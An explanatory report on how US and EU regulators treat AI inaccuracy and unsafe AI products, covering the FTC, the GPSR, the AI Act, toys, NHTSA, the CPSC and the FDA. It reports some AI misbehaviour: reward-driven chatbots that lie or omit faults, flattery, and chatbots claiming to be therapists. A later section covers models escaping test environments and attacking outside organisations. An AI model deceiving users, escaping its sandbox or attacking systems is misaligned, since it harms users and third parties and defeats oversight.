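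Safety training may also teach a chatbot to withhold correct information that a user asks for, such as the lethal dose of a medicine. PPC Land notes that the FTC does not explain where routine safety training ends and forbidden steering begins. Most people would expect a chatbot to refuse that question, so the omission should not mislead a reasonable consumer. But more cautious models refuse more questions, and at some point users may no longer expect the refusals.

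Some commenters accepted at least part of the idea. The libertarian Cato Institute, in its *Public Comment*, agreed with the FTC that state laws like Colorado's raise free-speech problems, but urged the agency to be restrained about its own powers and preferred education to regulation. The think tank R Street also commented, in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), as did FDD, which works on national security, in *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026). FDD regards the integrity of AI systems as a consumer protection issue because people now rely on them for financial, legal and medical guidance.

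The comment period on the FTC's proposed statement closed on 31 July 2026. At the end of August the official record still listed the statement as a proposal, and the FTC does not appear to have adopted a final version since. A final version would only set out how the agency reads Section 5, and courts could disagree.

### When nobody chose the behaviour

The FTC contrasts technical limits with design decisions, but much of what an AI system does fits neither description. For example, the developer of the car dealer's chatbot chose to reward it for sales but never decided that it should lie about a rival buyer.

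If an online shop trains an assistant with the same reward, the assistant might learn to leave out a product's faults, because customers who hear about them buy less. This could happen without anyone at the shop asking for it or noticing.

These omissions should probably be treated differently from an invented book title, because they are not random and serve the aim the shop selected. Customers think the assistant is looking for the product that suits them, but the shop has trained it to sell. If steering means pursuing an undisclosed aim, choosing the reward could count as steering, even though nobody chose the omissions. The shop might answer that it wanted good recommendations and only used sales to measure them.

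That answer would be more convincing from a developer that rewarded its chatbot for responses that human testers found helpful. If the testers preferred confident responses, the chatbot might learn to present guesses as facts. The developer would have wanted what its users want but measured it badly, which looks more like a technical limit. A chatbot can learn to flatter people in the same way.

If a developer discovers the problem, leaves the model as it is and keeps advertising accuracy, it has chosen to make that claim, even if it didn't choose the behaviour during training. It therefore makes more sense to ask what the company knew when it made its claims than whether anyone intended the behaviour from the start. But a company could then protect itself by not testing its model, unless authorities also expect it to have evidence for what it advertises, as the FTC did with DoNotPay.

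The FTC's mention of resource limits causes a similar problem. Freya's provider deliberately switches to a cheaper model, knowing that the new model will probably invent more sources. The FTC would probably still class the extra errors as hallucinations, because they come from limited resources.

EU law avoids much of this difficulty because it does not require intent. The shop has misled its customers if the assistant's omissions are likely to make the average customer buy something they otherwise wouldn't have. The AI Act separately bans certain deceptive techniques. But a European authority would lack evidence. AGCM could see what was wrong with DeepSeek's notice by opening the website, whereas each of the shop's customers sees only one conversation, and nothing in it shows that the assistant has left something out. An authority would have to test the assistant many times, or obtain the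 shop's records, before it knew there was anything to investigate.

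## Which European authorities can act against an unsafe AI product?

Market surveillance authorities can have a dangerous product corrected, withdrawn or recalled, even if its maker never misled anyone. Every member state has such authorities, and many have separate ones for toys, electrical goods and medical devices. Consumer authorities mainly deal with what companies tell people. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office, a department of the European Commission, has also been able to enforce rules against companies that develop general-purpose AI models, the kind behind most chatbots.

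The authorities' powers come from two main laws. The GPSR protects consumers' health and safety. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, mostly sorts AI systems by what people use them for.

### When is a product dangerous?

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/988 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), the GPSR, defines a product as any item that a business supplies to consumers or that consumers are likely to use, whether or not they pay for it. A product is safe if foreseeable use involves no risk, or "only the minimum risks compatible with the product's use", and dangerous otherwise.

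The GPSR protects health and safety but, unlike the PLD, not photographs or files. An authority can act under it before anybody is hurt. Risk means the probability of harm combined with its severity, so even a rare fault can make a product dangerous if it could kill a child.

Article 6 lists what authorities and manufacturers have to consider, including the product's design, its warnings and the vulnerability of its users. Two factors matter especially for AI:

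- Cybersecurity counts if an attack could affect safety. A stranger who copies a child's conversations with a toy has violated her privacy, but a stranger who can speak to her through the toy could put her in danger.
- A product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" also count. The smart heater that learns to ignore its overheating limit is an example.

As under the PLD, a product is not dangerous merely because a safer one exists.

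The GPSR mentions mental health in its recitals but not in its articles. Recital 19 repeats the World Health Organization's definition of health, which includes mental and social well-being. Recital 23 adds that safety assessments should cover the risk that connected products pose to mental health, especially children's. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of the EU general product safety legislative framework* (2025) tell manufacturers that a product's design should not cause depression, anxiety or poor sleep. An authority could therefore act over a companion chatbot that keeps teenagers awake, even though none of the teenagers could claim compensation under the PLD without a medically recognised illness.

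### Does the GPSR cover a chatbot?

The software inside a talking toy is part of the toy. Lawyers disagree about whether the GPSR covers standalone software, such as a chatbot app, because the regulation's definition of a product does not mention software.

While legislators were still negotiating the General Product Safety Regulation (GPSR), Project DISCO's *No, standalone software isn't a "product"* questioned whether software and a fountain pen should have to follow the same safety rules. According to Mason Hayes & Curran's *Application of the General Product Safety Regulation to Software*, the general view was that the GPSR covered software only as a component of a physical product. Then, about two weeks before the regulation took effect in December 2024, the Commission published a document stating that it also applied to digital products. Cooley's *European Commission* (2024), a law-firm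 alert, called this position controversial. The Commission's guidelines of November 2025 repeat it and give chatbots as an example. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) finds the inclusion of pure software questionable, given how the regulation came about.

The Commission can point to the words "any item" and to Article 6, under which manufacturers must consider separate items that change how a product works. Many such items are programs, which suggests that an item can be software.

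Its critics can answer that the legislators used "software" elsewhere in the GPSR but left it out of the definition, whereas the PLD lists it. Some of the duties also fit software badly. For example, a recall means getting consumers to return a product, and consumers can't return a chatbot that runs on its developer's servers. Authorities could still order the developer to fix the chatbot or stop offering it, so this objection seems weaker than the first.

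The GPSR also excludes services, so whether it covers software may depend on who is using the software. The Commission's guidelines treat gym equipment as covered because customers operate it themselves, as they largely do with a chatbot.

The guidelines are not binding, but Noerr expects national authorities to use them (*New Commission guidelines on the GPSR*, 2025). If the Commission is right, a chatbot developer must analyse the risks before release, offer a channel for safety complaints and have a responsible person in the EU. It must also report deaths and serious harm to health "associated with the use of" its product. That could include a suicide after long conversations with a chatbot, even if nobody had proved that the chatbot caused it. A developer that disagrees can challenge an authority's order in court, but only the Court of Justice can settle the matter for the whole EU.

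### From a complaint to a recall

Gustav, who lives in Denmark, buys his four-year-old daughter a talking bear from an online marketplace. The bear sends her questions to a chatbot on a company's servers and reads out the answers. One evening it tells her to climb onto the balcony railing to see the stars better. Gustav pulls her back before she falls.

Toys have their own EU safety law, so only parts of the GPSR apply to the bear, but they include the rules on alerts, marketplaces and recalls. The case could proceed like this:

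1. Gustav complains to the Danish authority, which has to follow up and tell him what it has done. He could also report the bear to the Commission, which passes on reports after checking them. Because his daughter is unhurt, the manufacturer does not have to file an accident report.
2. The authority buys a bear, tests it and asks the manufacturer for its safety documents. It can demand access to software embedded in the toy, but the dangerous answer came from a model that another company may run and may change at any time.
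3. If the authority finds the bear dangerous, it can require the manufacturer to correct it, withdraw it from shops or recall it from homes. It can also order the marketplace to remove the offer, and the marketplace has two working days to comply.
4. If the risk is serious, Denmark has to notify Safety Gate, the EU's rapid alert system for dangerous products, within four working days of the measure. The Commission has another four working days to check the notification before it passes it on to the other countries.
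5. In a recall, the manufacturer and the marketplace have to contact every buyer they can identify. A written notice must carry the heading "Product safety recall" and may not play down the danger with words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary". Gustav can normally choose between at least two of repair, replacement and a refund of at least the price he paid.

The third step is the hardest for an AI toy. An inspector can check a seam by pulling on it, but a toy bear may give a dangerous answer only once in several thousand conversations. The authority would have to test the bear many times, then decide how rare such answers must be for it to count as safe. An update to the chatbot might remove the danger without customers having to return the toy, but the authority would have to repeat its tests to find out.

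The current directive on toys dates from 2009 and deals mostly with physical, chemical and electrical hazards. The GPSR's general safety requirement applies to risks the directive does not cover. A new Toy Safety Regulation, which applies from August 2030, expressly covers children's mental health.

### AI toys so far

No EU authority appears to have issued a Safety Gate alert over what an AI toy told a child, even though countries use the system heavily. According to the European Commission's *Increased action against dangerous products in the EU in 2025* (2026), countries sent a record 4,671 alerts in 2025, and cosmetics and toys made up more than half.

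Typical toy alerts concern physical dangers. STC's *Recall Summary* (2026), a list of alerts from June, includes a soft toy whose stuffing a child could pull out and choke on. Authorities can also act when evidence of safety is missing. In March 2026 Ireland's consumer authority warned about an electronic pet that had sold about ten units in the country (CCPC's *Product recalls* (2026)). The toy lacked the required markings, and the authority had received no proof that it had passed the relevant safety tests. Acting on missing evidence may be the easiest way to deal with many AI toys, because the authority does not have to show that a toy gives dangerous answers.

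The closest European precedent is the recall of a children's smartwatch, the German-made Safe-KID-One. Iceland, which takes part in the alert system, ordered the recall in 2019 under the EU's law on radio equipment because strangers could use the watch's weak security to locate and call the child wearing it. Experts could demonstrate that security hole, which made it easier to prove than an AI product's tendency to say dangerous things.

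The most prominent case about what an AI toy says comes from the United Kingdom. Mortimer (2026) reported in *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* that a plush rabbit marketed for toddlers had given sexualised answers. It was one of at least 28 AI chatbot toys on sale there with no evidence of safety testing. Three weeks later, 52 members of the British parliament called for such toys to be taken off sale until their makers prove them safe (Mortimer, 2026, *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves*). One toy had repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony.

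The retailer Amazon acted first. By 3 December it had removed AI toys from brands including Miko, Curio and Alilo, according to the campaign group Fairplay, as reported in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026). More than 150 organisations and experts had asked Amazon and eBay to remove such toys, and the American consumer group PIRG had published a report on their risks. Amazon said that brands need its approval and must meet extra safety and privacy requirements. Fairplay found that Amazon had missed a few toys.

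Removing a listing prevents new sales but does nothing about the toys that families already own. A recall would reach those families and give them a remedy. It could also help an injured child who sued under the PLD.

### How the AI Act sorts AI systems

The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk. The Act bans some practices, such as social scoring and harmful manipulation. It imposes detailed duties on high-risk systems, limited transparency duties on some others, and almost none on the rest.

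A system can be high-risk in two ways. First, it may be a product covered by existing EU safety law, or a safety component of one, if that product needs an independent safety assessment. Robot-assisted surgery is an example. Second, it may be used for a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III of the act, such as sorting job applications, marking exams or deciding who gets a loan. Systems used for these purposes can be exempt from the high-risk category if they pose no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.

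An AI toy could fall into the first group, and Mason Hayes & Curran's *Product Liability Update for Consumer Products in the EU* (2024) mentions toys as possible high-risk products. The classification depends largely on whether the toy needs an independent assessment. Toy makers can often assess their own products by following EU standards, but those standards may not cover a chatbot's responses.

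Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifetime. For most products, accuracy is a quality issue. If Freya's chatbot is bad at finding old articles, she can complain to the company, but a safety authority has no reason to get involved. If a recruitment tool is equally bad at finding suitable applicants, its inaccuracy breaches a mandatory rule. A national authority can then order the company to correct the tool or take it off the market, even though the rejected applicants have suffered no injury.

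The article does not specify how accurate a system must be. A court asking whether a cancer app misses too many cancers faces the same problem. But the provider has to state the system's accuracy in its instructions, so an authority can at least check whether the system meets the provider's figures.

According to Mason Hayes & Curran, a breach of the AI Act could also trigger the PLD's presumption of a defect. That would help a patient injured by an inaccurate surgical system, but not a rejected applicant.

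These duties are not yet in force. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them, as Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, explains. The main dates are now:

| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| First eight bans, including harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of companies that develop general-purpose models | 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the AI Office from 2 August 2026 |
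| Duty to tell people that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 |
| Ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent, or of children | December 2026 |
| High-risk uses in Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products under existing safety laws | 2 August 2028 |

Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

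### Serious incidents and systemic risks

The AI Act also requires some companies to report serious incidents. Article 3 defines these as incidents or malfunctions of an AI system that directly or indirectly lead to any of the following:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights
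- serious harm to property or the environment

The word "indirectly" matters for AI because it covers harm that occurs after a person follows a system's advice. The definition does not itself require reporting. The reporting duties apply to providers of high-risk systems and of general-purpose models with systemic risk.

Systemic risk means possible large-scale harm from the most capable models. The AI Act presumes that a model carries this risk if a company used more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train it. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation among the risks. Developers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and protect the models against attack, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI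 Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026).

The AI Office enforces these duties. It can demand information, and if that is not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so. According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the office can request access to source code, and companies that refuse face fines. It can also require a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model.

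### What an ordinary chatbot can get wrong

A general chatbot is not high-risk just because it is often wrong. If an employer uses one to sort job applications, the high-risk rules apply to that use, and the employer may take on the duties of a provider. Freya's research into her village's history is not a listed use, so Article 15 sets no accuracy requirement for it.

Her invented articles are not a serious incident either. The flattery that leads someone to pay too much for a used car isn't one unless it also leads to much worse harm. Neither mistake is a systemic risk, even if the model behind the chatbot is powerful enough to have systemic-risk duties, because those duties concern large-scale harm. A wrong answer that reaches millions of people might eventually qualify, but a developer can meet its duties under the AI Act and still offer a chatbot that often invents books. For failures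 like these, the act requires little more than that users know they are dealing with an AI system.

Anna burned her hands after a chatbot told her to keep charging a swollen battery. If the burns are serious, her accident fits the definition of a serious incident. If the chatbot runs on a model with systemic risk, the model's developer may have to report the accident to the AI Office. Otherwise, the AI Act does not require anyone to report it, because the chatbot is not high-risk.

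National authorities can evaluate any AI system that they suspect of endangering health, safety or fundamental rights. They evaluate it against the AI Act, but few of the act's requirements apply to an ordinary chatbot. The Commission's guidelines assign the safety risks of low-risk AI products to the GPSR, but it is disputed whether the GPSR covers standalone software. If it does not, an authority might be unable to act against a chatbot that gives dangerous advice about batteries.

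### Who acts when an AI agent breaks out?

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations.

Most authorities have little legal basis to act in such a case. The GPSR protects consumers, but the victims were organisations. Computer crime laws generally require intent, and nobody at either company appears to have intended the intrusions. The AI Office does have a basis to act, because developers of the most capable models must address risks that include cyber offence and loss of control.

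*EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (Foo) reported on 31 July that the Commission was already discussing the incidents with OpenAI and Anthropic. In August the Commission sent information requests to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the act, according to *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also handed over documents voluntarily. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), citing Euronews, reports that the AI Office found these insufficient and sent the two companies formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, said the office's requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. On 9 October, a panel of scientific advisers held a special meeting on loss-of-control incidents,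 according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page.

The Commission had not opened formal proceedings by 6 December. Bloomberg's sources expected it to do so in December or January, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the two companies' replies. Fines can reach 3% of a company's yearly sales.

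The companies' best defence may be that the AI Act does not apply. It exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and the intrusions happened during tests. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think this exemption covers the intrusions. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, which hardly describes an accidental escape.

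The Commission has a better argument in Article 55, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may stem from the *development* of a model, as well as from its sale and use. This fits the view of Bloomberg's sources that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The argument is strongest if the model was already on the EU market when it escaped, because the developer clearly had these duties by then. If the developer had not yet released the model, the exemption is much harder to overcome.

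Timing could be another difficulty. The duties have applied to new models since August 2025, but the AI Office could not impose fines until August 2026, after the intrusion that OpenAI disclosed in July. The companies might argue that the office cannot punish them for conduct before it had the power to fine.

It is also unclear whether an intrusion is a serious incident. Nobody died, and a break-in does not necessarily cause serious harm to property. The voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which both companies have signed, is clearer and calls for a report on serious cybersecurity breaches within five days.

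Capacity may matter as much as legal powers. Before its enforcement powers began, the AI Office had 140 staff, 40 of them working on AI safety (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Office supervises developers around the world, while national authorities are responsible for most of the thousands of smaller products built on those developers' models.

### Which authority for which failure

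| Failure | Authority | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A talking bear's battery catches fire | National market surveillance authority for toys | Order a correction, withdrawal or recall, and alert other countries |
| The bear tells a child to climb a balcony railing | The same authority, if it can show that the bear is dangerous | The same powers |
| A chatbot app tells users to keep charging swollen batteries | National market surveillance authority, if the GPSR covers software on its own | Order the developer to fix the app or stop offering it |
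| A recruitment tool is too inaccurate | National authority under the AI Act, from 2 December 2027 | Order a correction or withdrawal, or impose a fine |
| A powerful model breaks into other companies' systems during a test | AI Office, if the AI Act covers the test | Demand information, evaluate the model, require changes or impose a fine |
| A company hides how often its chatbot invents sources | Consumer authority | Stop the practice or impose a fine |
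| A chatbot invents sources, and its developer is open about how often | No safety authority | None, though a paying user may have a claim under her contract |

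## How do American safety agencies decide whether a software failure is theirs?

Lawyers in Europe disagree about whether safety authorities can act against software that comes without a device. The same problem arises in the United States, where Congress split product safety among several agencies and gave each its own test. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can have a car recalled if a fault makes it dangerous. The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) covers most household goods, but probably only physical ones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and whether something is a medical device depends mainly on what its maker says it is for.

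Suppose a company licenses the same chatbot to a carmaker, a toymaker and the developer of a self-help app. If the chatbot turns off the headlights at night because the driver asked for less light, NHTSA can act. If it tells a child to climb a balcony railing, the CPSC can act against the toy. If it tells a depressed user to stop taking her medication, there may be no safety agency with the power to act.

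### When a car fault becomes a safety defect

Under a 1966 law, a carmaker has to tell owners about any defect related to motor vehicle safety and fix it for free. If the carmaker refuses, NHTSA can order a recall, but the company can fight the order in court. The government then has to prove that the car has a defect, which can be in its performance as well as its parts, and that the defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents, or of death or injury in an accident.

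The law does not specify how many failures make a defect, so the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, had to decide that in a series of cases against General Motors (GM).

The first case concerned wheels that broke apart on pickup trucks built between 1960 and 1965. GM accepted that this was dangerous but denied that the wheels were defective, and blamed owners for overloading their trucks. According to a memo published by the Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, the government obtained from GM 2,361 unverified reports of wheel failures and collected sworn statements from 160 owners. The government argued that so many failures proved a defect, whatever had caused them, and the trial judge agreed.

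In *United States of America v. General Motors Corporation* (1975), the D.C. Circuit appeals court held that a part is defective if it fails a significant number of times in normal operation. Failures caused by misuse that the manufacturer could reasonably foresee count, but those caused by ordinary ageing and wear do not. The government does not have to find the engineering cause.

Two years later the court considered when a defect relates to safety. A steering part called the pitman arm could snap in Cadillacs from 1959 and 1960. GM argued that the arms mostly broke at low speed, while drivers were parking, and had injured few people. GM won at trial, but the D.C. Circuit majority ruled for the government in *United States v. General Motors Corporation*. A driver who suddenly cannot steer is in danger, so NHTSA did not need a long record of injuries.

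The government was less successful in the D.C. Circuit's *United States v. General Motors (X-Car Lockup)* (1988), about compact cars whose rear wheels allegedly locked too early during braking. A wheel that falls apart has obviously failed, but any car can skid if the road is wet or the driver brakes too hard, so even many complaints about skidding did not prove a defect.

Under these rulings, NHTSA does not have to explain why a neural network ran a red light, which might be impossible, as long as it can show that the system does so too often. But driver-assistance software shares control with a person, so a carmaker can argue that the person caused the crash.

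### The screen that took the camera with it

If a car's music app freezes every morning, the owner has a quality complaint, and NHTSA has no power to order a recall. The same fault can become a safety defect if other functions depend on the same computer.

In January 2021 NHTSA asked Tesla to recall about 158,000 older cars because a memory chip in their touchscreen computers wore out after a few years and the screen went dark. Owners lost their maps and music, as well as the reversing camera, the controls for clearing a fogged windscreen and some warning sounds. Tesla recalled about 135,000 cars, although it did not agree that they had a safety defect and argued that such chips naturally wear out. The recall depended on the loss of the camera, windscreen controls and warnings. If the chip had controlled only the music, owners would have had to rely on their warranty.

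### Two million Teslas

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021 after several Teslas using Autopilot hit stationary emergency vehicles.

On 12 December 2023 Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly all the Teslas on American roads. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-838* (2023) describes the defect as controls that might not be enough to prevent drivers from misusing Autopilot's steering feature, rather than as bad steering. Treating this as a defect follows from the case about the truck wheels, because a carmaker can foresee that some people will stop paying attention when a car steers itself.

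Tesla did not agree with NHTSA's analysis but recalled the cars to settle the investigation, according to a timeline in AutoInformed. So no court had to decide whether weak safeguards against driver inattention are a defect.

NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports that investigators reviewed 956 crashes and set aside about half, for example because the data were incomplete or another vehicle was at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver would have had time to avoid or hit less hard. Foreseeable misuse appeared to play a role in at least 13 fatal crashes.

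### Did the update work?

Tesla fixed the cars with an update sent over the internet. The update made warnings more prominent, added checks on whether the driver was paying attention, and could suspend the steering feature for people who repeatedly ignored the warnings. According to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026), 2,007,492 cars had received it by January 2026, almost 99% of those recalled. Most recalls that require owners to visit a garage reach a much smaller share of cars.

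In April 2024 NHTSA opened a second inquiry, this time into whether the update was an adequate remedy. It listed 20 crashes of the kinds it had already identified. It was also concerned that owners had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it.

Twenty crashes among two million cars are not enough to prove that the update failed. NHTSA would need to know how far people drove with Autopilot before and after the update, and how often they crashed. A mechanic can test a new brake hose by pressurizing it, but this update works only if it changes how drivers behave. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion.

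### When the software breaks traffic law

More recent investigations concern how the software itself drives. Tesla's Full Self-Driving system can follow a route through a city, handling turns and traffic lights, but a driver must supervise it. In October 2025 NHTSA began a preliminary investigation of 2.88 million cars with the system, after reports that it ran red lights and drove on the wrong side of the road. The agency was reviewing 58 reports, which included 14 crashes and 23 injuries, according to Sina's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026), a repost of a Xinhua news agency article. A year earlier NHTSA had opened a similar investigation into crashes in poor visibility.

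Tesla can argue that the driver should have braked, but running a red light is easier to recognise as a failure than skidding is, and the 1975 ruling makes the carmaker responsible for foreseeable inattention too. NHTSA would still have to show that the failures were numerous enough. Frequent updates to the system make this harder because reports about an old version may not describe the current one.

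In June 2026 the agency opened a special investigation after a Tesla using an automated driving feature hit a house in Texas at high speed and killed a 76-year-old woman inside (ABC News, *Top auto regulator opens special probe*, 2026). By October it was also reviewing a petition, covering about 1,000 vehicles, which claims that Tesla's Robotaxis speed in active school zones (Lambert, *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, 2026).

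Speeding might not be a malfunction, since a developer could have set the software to keep up with traffic. A recall would still be possible, because a car can be dangerous even when it does exactly what its designers intended. Waymo, a robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, had no supervising drivers to blame when it recalled more than 3,000 vehicles in December 2025 because their software could drive past stopped school buses.

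### Does the CPSC need a physical product?

The *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) defines a consumer product as "any article, or component part thereof" that a business makes or distributes for people to use at home, at school, in recreation or elsewhere. The definition excludes cars, medical devices and several other goods that have their own regulators. Companies must report defects that could create a substantial risk of injury, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission can require them to repair or replace the product or refund its price.

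Safety agencies have little difficulty deciding whether a software failure is theirs when the software is inside a physical product. In 2014 the CPSC announced a recall of about 440,000 Nest smoke alarms. Owners could silence an alarm by waving at it, but other movements nearby could trigger the same feature and delay the alarm during a fire. Nest disabled the feature with an update. The talking bear that Gustav bought would also be an article, even though its answers come from a distant server, and the CPSC could act against the bear without deciding whether the chatbot is one of its components.

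The CPSC's authority over an app without hardware is more doubtful. The argument for including it is that businesses distribute apps for people's personal use, and that Congress wanted to protect the public from unreasonable risks of injury. But the statute covers "articles," and in ordinary English an article is a thing. In *ClearCorrect v. ITC* (2015), another federal appeals court held that "articles" in a trade law meant material things, not digital files sent over the internet. That ruling does not bind the CPSC, which applies a different statute, but an app developer would cite it. The user's phone is an article, but a bad answer from an app does not make the phone defective.

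A chatbot also rarely injures anyone directly. The Act defines "risk of injury" as a risk of death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness. That definition would cover a suicide but might not cover months of loneliness.

The CPSC's work on technology has concentrated on physical products. Its 2018 hearing on internet-connected products covered hazards such as fires and burns but left out privacy and data security. CPSC's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products* proposes a way to assess products that contain AI. According to Retail Consumer Products Law's *CPSC Publishes Report on Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, staff would look at what the AI does, how it might affect consumers, and whether it could change the product over time. This approach would suit a heater that learns to ignore its overheating limit, but it does not settle whether an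 app is a consumer product.

Asked in January 2024 about regulating AI under a 1972 statute, CPSC chair Alexander Hoehn-Saric said the agency was doing "a lot of good work with the statute we have", according to ETCentric's *CES* (2024). More recent statements mostly concern the CPSC's own potential use of AI. In *Statement of Commissioner Mary T. Boyle on Proposed Consumer Safety Technology Act*, Boyle (2025) welcomed a bill for a pilot programme that would use AI to help keep dangerous products from consumers. President Trump removed both Hoehn-Saric and Boyle in May 2025, so their views may be a poor guide to what the agency will do next.

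### Wellness or treatment?

In 2025, almost one in five Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had asked an AI chatbot for mental health advice, according to GAO's *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from Congress's audit office. Whether the FDA regulates such a chatbot depends mainly on its intended use.

A medical device is an article intended to diagnose, treat or prevent a disease, or to otherwise affect the body. The definition lists physical things, such as machines and implants, but the FDA also regulates software. Congress confirmed this indirectly in 2016 by excluding only certain software functions from the definition. One exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating or preventing disease.

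FDA's *General Wellness* (2026), guidance that the agency updated in January, explains how it applies this exclusion. It also describes other low-risk wellness products that may be devices but against which the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules. The self-help app could therefore have a different status depending on its advertising, even if the code stayed the same:

| What the developer claims | How the FDA would probably treat the app |
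|---|---|
| It answers questions on any subject | Not a device, because it has no medical purpose |
| It helps people relax and manage stress | Not a device, because it is wellness software |
| It tracks sleep and exercise, which may help people live well with anxiety | Possibly a device, but the FDA would not enforce its rules if the risk is low |
| It helps treat an anxiety disorder | A medical device, which will usually need FDA authorisation |

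A general chatbot that its developer never offered for treatment is not a device, even if thousands of people use it as a therapist. It therefore does not need the wellness exception.

The FDA does not have to accept a company's description of its product. In 2025 it sent a warning letter to WHOOP, whose wristband estimated blood pressure. WHOOP called this a wellness feature, but the FDA considered it medical because doctors use blood pressure to diagnose disease. According to Foley & Lardner's *Digital Health Policy* (2026), the letter added to companies' confusion about what they may claim, and the FDA's 2026 guidance tries to reduce that confusion. The guidance now allows such estimates under certain conditions, including that the figures are validated.

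A chatbot complicates this approach because it can make medical claims of its own. At an FDA advisory meeting in November 2025, two researchers reported that many chatbots falsely claim to be licensed therapists. If a company put that claim in an advertisement, it would be strong evidence that the company intended the chatbot for treatment. When the chatbot makes the claim in a private conversation, the company can say that it never intended this and had trained the chatbot not to do it. That defence is less convincing once the company knows about the problem and doesn't fix it.

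The guidance limits the wellness policy to low-risk products and gives lasers and implants as examples of products that are too dangerous. However, the exclusion for wellness software in the law itself does not mention risk. Congress allowed the FDA to regulate some other kinds of excluded software if they are likely to have serious health consequences, but did not make this exception for wellness software. A developer could therefore argue that an app with a genuine wellness purpose remains outside the FDA's powers even if it turns out to be dangerous.

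### What the FDA has decided so far

The chair limited the November 2025 meeting to products intended for mental health conditions, which excluded general chatbots, according to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). The committee considered a hypothetical chatbot that doctors would prescribe to adults with major depression. Members wanted well-designed clinical trials, warnings about overuse and continued monitoring after release, and they discussed a button that would connect the patient to emergency help, according to FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025). A developer that makes no medical claim can offer similar conversations without any of these measures.

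Public speakers at the meeting disagreed about whether that is reasonable. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, called the distinction between wellness and treatment flawed because a vulnerable user's mild problem can quickly become a crisis. Thomas Hull spoke for the company behind Ash, an app for stress and relationship problems. He argued that people turn to AI because they cannot get care and that a well-designed wellness chatbot can help them at low risk.

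Both have a point, but Hull's argument depends on the app recognising when a conversation has gone beyond wellness. Telling users at the outset that the app cannot diagnose them does not ensure that it will. Regulation could also make it harder for injured users to hold a company responsible. Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen warned that a company might cite FDA authorisation in its defence.

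In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI in medical devices. The agency proposes to judge risk by what the software does, from giving information to acting on its own, and by what could happen if somebody relied on a wrong answer. It also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before release in return for closer monitoring afterwards. However, Covington points out in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) that the paper does not settle which generative AI functions are devices.

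The paper does not change any rules. On its page for FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the agency adds that the paper does not address whether it would need new legal powers. Patients, healthcare providers and companies sent hundreds of comments, according to Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*

MedTech Dive reported in September that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with some form of AI, but none with generative AI. Some patients can still receive such treatment through a pilot programme that lets selected companies collect data from real patients without prior authorisation. One of these companies provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent. The FDA also plans guidance on clinical evidence for digital mental health devices, but it still does not supervise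 general chatbots.

### Between the FDA and the CPSC

The FDA's wellness guidance notes that a medical device is generally not a consumer product under the CPSC's main statute, and that the two agencies may consult each other about which of them is responsible. A massage cushion that is not a medical device is still an article, so the CPSC can have it recalled when it overheats. But a self-help app that is not a medical device may not be an article either, in which case neither agency can order its developer to fix it.

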